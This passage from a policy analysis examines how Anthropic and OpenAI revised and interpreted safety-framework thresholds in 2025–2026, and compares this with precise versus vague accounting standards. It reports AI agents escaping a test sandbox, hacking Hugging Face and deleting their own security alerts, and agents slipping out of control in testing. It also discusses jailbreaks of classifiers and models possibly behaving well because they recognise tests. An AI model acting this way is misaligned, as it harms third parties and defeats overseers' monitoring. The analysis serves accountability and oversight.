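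The damage may extend beyond one policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary promises when governments might have considered tougher rules. Thomas partly accepted the point about recruitment but disputed the one about regulation. Ruben Bloom, another LessWrong contributor, had heard two assurances that didn't hold, first in 2022 that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, and later that the scaling policy was the reason to trust the company.

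Most of the critics didn't want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company should never have published it, but wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came around. They reasoned that Anthropic would either pause and fall behind, invoke its escape clause, or drop the commitment openly, and that dropping it openly was best. The escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the risk competitors were already creating.

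Williams and Freund still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability level. These promises would have demanded little and didn't depend on competitors. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

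Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits and not assume that loosening a commitment is wrong in itself. Mowshowitz replies that the anger was the enforcement mechanism, since nothing else stopped the company from breaking its word. Both describe lost trust, the part of the amendment cost that discourages good and bad changes alike. The prospect of losing trust didn't prevent the loosening in this case, but it may have helped delay it by a year.

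Critics also complained that Anthropic treated politics as something it could not influence. One commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, argued that leading AI companies help to create political will, and that Anthropic's chief executive should be telling the public that a pause is possible. Williams and Freund made a milder version of the point. In November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, so the company has since done some of what they asked.

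### One threshold in five wordings

The threshold for automated AI research is the clearest example of how a definition can become outdated. In October 2024, it covered AI that could "significantly advance" AI development. In March 2025, Anthropic split it in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities.

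If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main dangers from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how Anthropic had dealt with them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but admitted that crossing it was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and the requirement. The single replacement threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year", which was how Anthropic had already been interpreting the higher threshold.

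The timing looks bad because the company removed the threshold just as its models were approaching it. However, it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its later models without first determining whether they had crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day, so the practical loss was smaller than the change in wording suggests. Still, a company could be sure the reports would continue only if it trusted itself to keep writing them, and outsiders had lost the right to expect them under the old rule.

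Readers soon found that the new wording was ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubled the rate at which capabilities improved, or only that it doubled researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, which came out 37 days after version 3.0, specified the first meaning. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the overall rate would produce an 81-fold gain. If AI doubled only the rate of algorithmic progress, the gain would be 27-fold (3 × 9), which is one and a half times the normal rate and well short of the threshold.

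In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic addressed the possibility that AI speeds up research a great deal while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided this wouldn't count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It now compares progress with the fastest rate over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Anthropic admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

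This last change came a week before July 15, the date for which Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models. METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. The change made the threshold harder to meet by excluding one way of crossing it. The stated reason is sensible, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was dodging a result. But a company that can reword a threshold a week before measuring its models against it will always be open to that suspicion.

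Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met. On November 2, it said in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed an amendment eight days later saying that it had. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Waiting for benchmark results would have meant learning about the acceleration after it had happened, but Zinner notes that outsiders can't check most of the forecasts behind the decision.

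According to Karnofsky, crossing the higher threshold under the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. The new policy instead requires it to follow through on a list of plans, which include keeping and analyzing records of all critical AI development, doing ambitious security research, and writing progress reports that an outsider reviews. Anthropic kept the threshold through four rewordings but made its requirements much weaker.

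The declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid about its models when candor doesn't force a pause, though a company selling shares also has legal reasons not to mislead investors. The first reports under version 3.0 weren't especially convincing. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. According to Zinner, METR's evaluators also thought the public version of the August report understated how much research had sped up.

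### Which changes support waiting

The table lists the main changes in order. Quotation marks show a company's own words, and the other entries are summaries.

| Version | Old wording | New wording | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive alone needs ASL-3 safeguards | The same ability is a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing | The level first chosen didn't call for ASL-3 | Corrected an error |
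| Anthropic 2.0 | Sixfold buffer below a threshold | Informal estimates of how abilities will grow | The science couldn't support an exact buffer | Corrected an error by loosening |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months | Frequent rounds left less time for good tests | Loosened |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards | Thresholds don't fall neatly into levels | Loosened |
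| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion has its own thresholds | Persuasion is no longer tracked | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm | Loosened |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | The threats don't warrant protection against them | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" | For the whole rewrite: preset levels proved ambiguous | Loosened |
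| Anthropic 3.0 | No training or deployment without safeguards that keep risk "below acceptable levels" | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry | Others would go ahead while Anthropic paused | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Two years of progress in one, with two possible meanings | Double the rate of progress in overall capabilities | Readers found the wording unclear | Corrected an ambiguity |
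| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Formal thresholds begin at the critical level | "Tracked" levels come first | To respond once risks are significant, before they are critical | Tightened |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Unclear whether steady progress could count | Steady progress doesn't count | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement | Corrected an ambiguity and narrowed the threshold |

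Only a change that came from learning more about models, threats or tests supports the case for waiting. The best examples are the self-copying threshold and the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic wrote before the science was ready and had to replace. The testing interval is a partial example, though some of its burden was just staff time. Anthropic corrected all three in its first revision, and the only harm on record is some rushed testing.

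The rewordings of the research threshold reflect mistakes in drafting more than in measurement. Waiting wouldn't obviously have helped, because readers found the double meaning only after Anthropic had published the threshold. Anthropic made four amendments within 134 days of version 3.0, so it was hardly locked in to its early wording.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and weakened its promises on state-level security mainly because of competition and cost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A perfect test wouldn't have removed those competitors or made the security easier to build. Poor measurement contributed indirectly, since Anthropic thinks clearer evidence of danger would have strengthened its case for collective action. This is an argument for better tests, and it gives no reason to think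 a vaguer threshold would have worked.

The remaining loosenings fit neither group well. OpenAI's removal of persuasion was a choice about scope, based on which harms it considered serious enough for the framework. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list in version 3.0 without explaining why, according to Williams and Freund. In version 3.4 it also stopped giving unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, mainly to protect sensitive information. Counting all these as "thresholds that had to change" would overstate the case for waiting.

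This sorting relies on the companies' own stated reasons, and a company would rather blame immature science than admit that a safeguard was expensive. The sample is also small and self-selected. METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks in 2025, and the three here volunteered early and kept a public record. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic because it published the most detailed reasons. It is unknown how a reluctant company would treat an early threshold.

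The record is also biased against precise thresholds, because everyone can see that a number failed when a company changes it, whereas a company can change what it means by "acceptable" without editing a word. A vague standard can therefore seem to have worked over time. A fair comparison would require a similar developer that had kept full discretion, along with a record of its internal decisions. The number of revisions also doesn't show whether the thresholds were good, since no catastrophe has tested them.

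The thresholds that companies left undefined are the most direct test of waiting. In 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and deliberately left the higher levels for later, when it expected to understand them better. It set itself a deadline to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it built ASL-3 models, which Hubinger had cited as one reason to take the policy seriously. Anthropic dropped the deadline on March 31, 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3 safeguards, and abandoned the higher levels in February 2026 without having fully defined them.

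OpenAI also left the safeguards for its Critical level to a later revision. It doesn't appear to have published a third version before it found that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Both companies had postponed the hardest part until they knew more, and both needed it for their models before they had written it.

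## Decisions made at a threshold in 2025 and 2026

When a model nears a threshold, the company has to interpret its own wording, usually with a product waiting for release. Loose wording may let it reach a better decision than a mechanical rule would, but may also let it pick the least burdensome reading. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened, but it helps to know whether the company announced its reading before it needed one, and whether the decision required it to give anything up. Anthropic faced such a choice in May 2025, and OpenAI faced three in 2026.

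### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covered any model that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using them. "Significantly" leaves about as much room for judgment as OpenAI's "meaningful". But Anthropic also applied a cannot-rule-out rule, under which serious doubt about whether a model was below the threshold was enough to require ASL-3.

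The doubt grew over two models, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold, but it did better than earlier models on some tasks related to biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better still, including on tasks about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. None of this showed that a novice could build a weapon with its help, and results from the large laboratory trial on novices were not yet available. Anthropic said it was still working out whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards.

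Anthropic made the decision itself, mostly in advance. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put stronger protections on its next frontier model even if it hadn't yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start finding their flaws. But it kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that had improved less, under ASL-2.

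The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also searched past traffic for misuse, paid outsiders who found jailbreaks, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of finding a new jailbreak. To make the model's weights harder to steal, it limited how much data could leave its network and required two people to authorize certain actions. The drawbacks were moderate. The safeguards required some extra computing and blocked some legitimate questions by mistake, though vetted organizations could get exemptions. Anthropic could also reverse the decision, and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further study showed that the old safeguards were enough.

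Outsiders could check the jailbreak protections by attacking them, and the bounty gave them a reason to try. They could check much less of the reasoning about the threshold, because Anthropic kept its detailed threat models secret to avoid suggesting ways to cause harm. They also had little basis for judging Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* complains that the policy then in force didn't publicly define ASL-4. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 promise to define it was out of date, because Anthropic had since changed how the levels worked.

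The decision to activate ASL-3 looks like a good one, but the vague wording contributed little to it. Nobody had to settle what "significantly assist" meant, because the rule for doubtful cases led to the same decision either way. A numerical threshold with the same rule would have done so too. The decision also placed a burden on the company, which makes it hard to call self-serving, although Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement that same month. It helped a great deal that the safeguards were a small enough burden to apply without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Stopping work would be too large a burden to impose without such proof.

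### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition in the wrong column

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.

The dispute concerned what follows from that rating. The framework has a table with separate columns for each threshold's ability, risk and required safeguards. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI listed safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use of the model by the company's own staff and systems. The safeguards column attaches no further condition, but the risk column describes a model that could evade OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability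 to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

A second table, on less understood dangers, adds to the uncertainty about which High models needed the misalignment safeguards. In its row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that a model rated High in any tracked category requires a "misalignment" safeguards report. This could apply to every High model or only to those with long-range autonomy.

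The evidence on hacking was fairly strong. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's tests, which were based on competition puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it announced that it could not rule out High and applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

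The evidence on autonomy was much weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the model possessed the autonomy such a scenario would require.

Several results in the same document support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI itself said the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that collected security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had set off. But it failed the scenarios with the hardest defenses and solved none of the challenges in a test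 of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular. A fair reader could conclude that the model probably lacked the autonomy to do severe harm, but could hardly have ruled out that it had that autonomy.

OpenAI therefore used two burdens of proof for the same model. It applied safeguards for hacking because it was unsure of the model's abilities, but treated uncertainty about autonomy as enough reason not to apply safeguards there. The framework's wording allowed both decisions because OpenAI had never written down what to do when it could not measure long-range autonomy.

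OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found that the misuse safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and the company released the model. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran two layers of automated monitoring, penalized suspicious accounts, and asked heavy users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. However, the UK's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak in about ten hours that worked across many of the test requests, given repeated tries. Testers hired by OpenAI found six complete jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and the company decided to fix them without delaying the launch.

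OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring didn't prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report on internal use would require. If that requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had not met it, so the dispute is largely about whether it applied.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that this broke OpenAI's adherence duty under SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied any breach. A company spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that a less capable OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own,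 and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had always meant the safeguards to depend on autonomy and would make this clearer in a later version. There is some basis for this reading, since a model that can't act for long without direction has less chance of defeating its monitors, and the risk column does mention the condition. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the text ambiguous. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* apparently treated it as clear too, and had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards well before anyone had a stake in the answer.

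OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document that announced the release, and the other interpretation would have put the company in breach. Outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a drafting mistake or trying to avoid the requirement. Either way, the vague wording didn't lead to a better decision. OpenAI agreed that internal use of such models was becoming a real risk and said it was speeding up work on the missing safeguards, so the wording only allowed it to continue in the meantime.

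*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) had made the general point four months before the Codex release. The release supports the paper on the misalignment requirement, which did not hold the first time it mattered. It also suggests that a framework can influence a company without guaranteeing anything, since OpenAI applied the misuse safeguards even though it was unsure they were required.

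### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released and rated High, and of a stronger, unreleased model. Agents running on the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21.

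Some experts argued that a model with this ability had reached Critical. One route to that level requires exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, and the other requires "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets.

The attack itself was the main evidence, and it was unusually realistic because no one had to extrapolate from a simulated network to a real one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold covered the attack, since the models had worked independently over a weekend, tried one approach after another and combined several unknown flaws. But Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The phrase "all severity levels" might require flaws of the most serious kind, such as those that give an attacker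 control of a computer's operating system, and it was unclear whether the models had used any.

That doubt affects only the first route. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the models' strategy was "novel", and the threshold defines neither word. Experts could therefore know roughly what the models had done to a real company and still be unable to say whether the models had reached the threshold. Better measurement would not have solved this, because the missing information was what OpenAI meant by those words.

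Only OpenAI could decide whether the models were Critical, and for some time it gave no public answer. When asked, a spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by a board committee. On August 7, OpenAI said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it didn't mention the stronger, unreleased model involved in the attack. On September 1, it called Astra, which had played no part in the attack, the first model it was designating Critical. This implies that OpenAI had not designated the unreleased model Critical, but it gave no reasons in either announcement.

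A Critical rating obliges OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead took narrower but still substantial measures. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks.

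The company admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It also concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Testers have good reason to switch off such safeguards when they want to know what a model can do, but they must then rely on the test environment to contain the model, which it failed to do in this case.

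The incident also reopened the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, OpenAI had said that the internal misalignment safeguards were required when High hacking ability was combined with long-range autonomy. By July it had models that reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were. The attack provided the evidence about autonomy that the proxy tests could not, but it harmed a third party. Whether the disputed safeguards would have stopped the attack is unknown, and GPT-5.3-Codex was a different model. Still, if OpenAI had decided in February that doubt about autonomy was enough to require the safeguards, it would have had five months to build them.

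This is the least satisfactory of the four cases for outsiders. They could compare the attack with the threshold and form an opinion, as Calvin and Johnston did, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had judged the unreleased model to be below Critical, was still deciding, or preferred not to say. Its selective pause may well have been more sensible than halting everything, but a company trying to avoid the Critical label, which carried an obligation to halt, might have done the same.

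### Astra reaches the top level

OpenAI handled Astra much more openly. On August 7, seventeen days after disclosing the attack, it announced that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in hacking. It said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It published this while the model was still in development, when few outsiders could have found out for themselves.

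The evidence grew over the next three and a half weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. All 20 had become public too recently to cause the contamination problems of the older test. Astra got much further than GPT-5.6 Sol using far less text, and it also discovered two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it found a chain of flaws that let a web page take over the computer displaying it, and another that gave an ordinary user of a well-protected operating system an administrator's powers.

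On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. The UK institute's later tests on a hardened network supported that rating. OpenAI made the decision itself, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex, and did not name the people responsible in this announcement or the one on August 7.

The threshold came with demands that OpenAI had written sixteen months earlier. The table compares them with what it did.

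| What the 2025 framework provided for | What OpenAI did for Astra |
|---|---|
| A halt to development at Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that failed new security rules, paused some training for two weeks, and held back its largest training run until August 28. Other Astra work continued |
| Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development | Isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and monitoring of all Astra use involving tools |
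| Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | More refusals of harmful requests, automatic stopping of unauthorized actions, and restricted access to the strongest hacking functions |
| An updated framework, which OpenAI "expected" to issue before any model reached Critical | Announced changes to the framework on August 18, then designated Astra under the old text |

The development safeguards had drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the checks could also interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some that had nothing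 to do with hacking.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on the wording, which covers only a model that has reached Critical and lacks sufficient safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. When it declared on September 1 that the model had reached that level, it considered its safeguards sufficient, and it had restarted the largest training run four days earlier. On a literal reading, the model never met both conditions at once, so the obligation to halt never took effect.

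The other feature is that the halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard and judges whether its safeguards meet it. A company could comply with such a rule by halting for only a few hours. *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards in some detail but sets out no separate standard that an outsider could compare them with.

OpenAI had earlier treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply the High level's misuse safeguards to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, but for Astra the same phrase led to a partial pause. The framework called for extra protection during the development of models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and OpenAI provided it but did not treat doubt as a reason to stop. In the 40-or-80 example, a developer became less willing to admit that it had crossed a threshold when admitting it meant an expensive pause. The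 timing of the Critical designation is consistent with that, but equally consistent with OpenAI needing three weeks to gather proper evidence.

The threshold may not have caused most of the pausing. *Path to Astra* ties the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, while the August 18 announcement gives both the attack and the early results on Astra as reasons for slowing down. The August 7 finding did lead directly to stricter rules for Astra and to monitoring whenever it used tools. But a real attack on another company seems to have influenced OpenAI at least as much as the threshold it wrote in 2025.

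OpenAI nevertheless has a respectable case for what it did. Training a model to obey restrictions is part of developing it, so halting all work on Astra would have stopped that training too. OpenAI moved its safety research to the new secure environments first. It also reported that, in a simulation based on the Hugging Face test with the cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. A model can behave well because it recognizes a test, and OpenAI designed this one with a known incident in mind, so the result calls for some caution. But if the improvement is even partly real, a selective pause was better than a complete one.

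This is the strongest of the four cases for discretion. OpenAI lost time and money because of the decision, it volunteered the bad news twice, and a strictly literal halt could have done harm. The pause may still have been too short and the safeguards too weak. Outsiders could read OpenAI's test results and expect more in the document accompanying the launch, but they could not check the state of its research clusters on August 28, when the largest run resumed.

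A more precise rule could have allowed the same sensible exceptions. OpenAI might have written in advance that it would stop all training except safety work at the first "cannot rule out" finding, and would resume once a named outside group had tested the new environments. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching levels that had been hypothetical when the framework was written. OpenAI was still making the decision that the framework was meant to guide.

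### California goes to court

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office had already been investigating the company and had served it with a subpoena around the end of September, as announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

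The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes that predate SB 53, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. Neither that page nor the introduction mentions SB 53, although its adherence duty makes it seem the obvious law for such a case. The state may still rely on SB 53 later in the complaint. California's unfair-competition law covers "unlawful" business practices in general, so prosecutors can use it to bring in breaches of other laws.

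The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI removed protections during experiments, missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it to the company. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but in the introduction it doesn't say which policies or whether any model had reached High or Critical. The nuisance claim is based on the danger to other people's computers. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

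These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the suit's portrayal. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that a spokesperson said the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

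The suit complicates the argument about precise wording because the state found grounds to sue without having to establish that OpenAI had crossed a numbered line. A company whose lawyer removes every number from its framework to avoid liability under SB 53 can therefore still be sued under general law. But general law is better at dealing with damage than at making a company keep a precaution. The state sued four months after an attack on an outside company, whereas it has announced no enforcement over the Midas Project's February complaint, which concerned a safeguard that was missing before anything had gone wrong.

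Even a government has had difficulty finding out what happened. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reported the accusation that OpenAI stonewalled the state's investigators. In the complaint, the state says its subpoenas produced mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, an advocacy group with no subpoena power has little chance of proving that a company misjudged a vague threshold.

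The state's case seems strongest on OpenAI's more concrete assurances. A court can compare a claim of constant oversight with the company's monitoring records, and OpenAI has already said that its monitoring didn't cover every run. A court would find it much harder to judge the framework's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because OpenAI could produce a reasoned judgment by its own Safety Advisory Group that it had done so.

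## Precise and vague standards in accounting and monetary policy

For years, American accountants applied a precise version of a rule while international accountants applied a vague version of it, so researchers could compare how people behaved under each. Monetary policy provides a different test. In 2012 and 2013, two central banks tied a promise about interest rates to a number they knew was an imperfect guide, and both replaced it in early 2014.

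### Leases just under the line

A company that leases a machine for nearly all of its working life is in much the same position as one that borrowed money to buy it. The older accounting standards treated such a deal as a "capital lease", which put the machine and the debt on the company's balance sheet. An "operating lease" stayed off the balance sheet, so the company looked less indebted. American rules set the threshold at 75% of the machine's useful life, while international rules set it at "the major part" of that life.

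A precise standard encourages people to rearrange the deal, while a vague one encourages them to make optimistic estimates. Suppose a machine lasts ten years and a manager wants to keep the lease debt off the balance sheet. Under the American test, the manager can comply by signing a seven-year lease, a practice accountants call structuring. Under the international test, an auditor can object that seven years is the major part of the machine's life, but the manager can reply that the machine will probably last fourteen.

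Structuring happens on a large scale. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, describes a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas of an American standard that moved capital leases from the footnotes to the balance sheet. After the change, companies that had used many capital leases cut back on them and took on more operating leases.

In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to describe clients who seemed to be manipulating their earnings. The auditors recalled 515 attempts. Managers were more likely to structure transactions to manipulate earnings when the accounting standard was precise, and more likely to manipulate them without structuring transactions when the standard was vague. Auditors were less likely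 to demand a correction in these two cases.

The sample contains only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, so it can't show which wording leads to more manipulation overall. Auditors were also more likely to require corrections from small clients, which is discouraging for AI because the outsiders who review AI companies are far smaller than the companies.

### Executives under both wordings

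Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, tested whether precise or vague standards lead to worse behavior. They had financial executives decide how to report the same lease under one type of standard or the other. Those under the vaguer standard reported less aggressively. A strong audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) restrained executives under the precise standard but made no clear difference under the vague one.

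The usual explanation is that a bright line gives executives an excuse. An executive who stays below 75% can point to the rule, while one who relies on "the major part" has to defend a judgment to auditors and regulators. The consulting firm Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), which puts the number of executives at nearly 100, suggests they may have feared lawsuits.

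Several other experiments had similar results, including one with 96 accounting students reported in *Effects of the Type of Accounting Standards and Motivation*. In a 2004 experiment by Psaros and Trotman, which Hunter and colleagues summarize, participants decided whether to leave another entity out of a company's accounts. Only marginally more of them left it out under precise rules.

An experiment by Peytcheva, also summarized there, is the most relevant to the grey zone. Participants had to say whether a photograph showed a duck or a rabbit, and earned more for saying rabbit. When the picture was clear, it made no difference whether the guidelines were precise or vague. When it was ambiguous, fewer participants gave the profitable answer under vague guidelines than under precise ones. This weakens the argument that precise wording matters more when evidence is doubtful. However, a precise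 rule for classifying a picture differs from a cannot-rule-out rule, which resolves doubt in advance against the person who profits.

Evidence from real accounts is mixed. Collins and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, compared matched Fortune Global 500 companies that reported under American or international rules between 2007 and 2009. Their results agreed with the experiment on executives. *The standard-setters' toolkit* examined retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, over a period when Australia and the UK switched to international standards. It found, however, that neither removing the bright lines nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased the use of capital leases. Comparing accounts before and after a switch leaves fewer rival explanations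 than comparing companies in different countries, so this finding seriously challenges the claim that vague wording improves behavior.

The most important qualification concerns what the executives stood to gain. Hunter and colleagues gave a lease decision to 135 experienced preparers of accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers. Hunter and colleagues varied two things:

- The standard required a capital lease if the term was "greater than 75%" of the machine's useful life, or if it was for "the major part" of it.
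- The executives' company shares could be sold at any time, or not for five years.

As in the earlier work, the precise standard led to more inflated earnings when the executives could sell the shares at once. But when they had to hold the shares for five years, the precise standard led to less inflated earnings.

An AI company racing to release a model before a competitor is probably closer to the first group. If the result carries over to AI, a precise threshold is most open to gaming when a developer is in a hurry. The developer could stop elicitation when the measured capability is just below the threshold, which would be like signing a seven-year lease.

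But the usual explanation is that vague wording restrained the executives because they expected someone to challenge them. Outside auditors examined their books, and regulators could demand changes. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the experts who backed OpenAI's judgment were its own. A vague standard without an outside checker lacks what seems to have made the executives careful.

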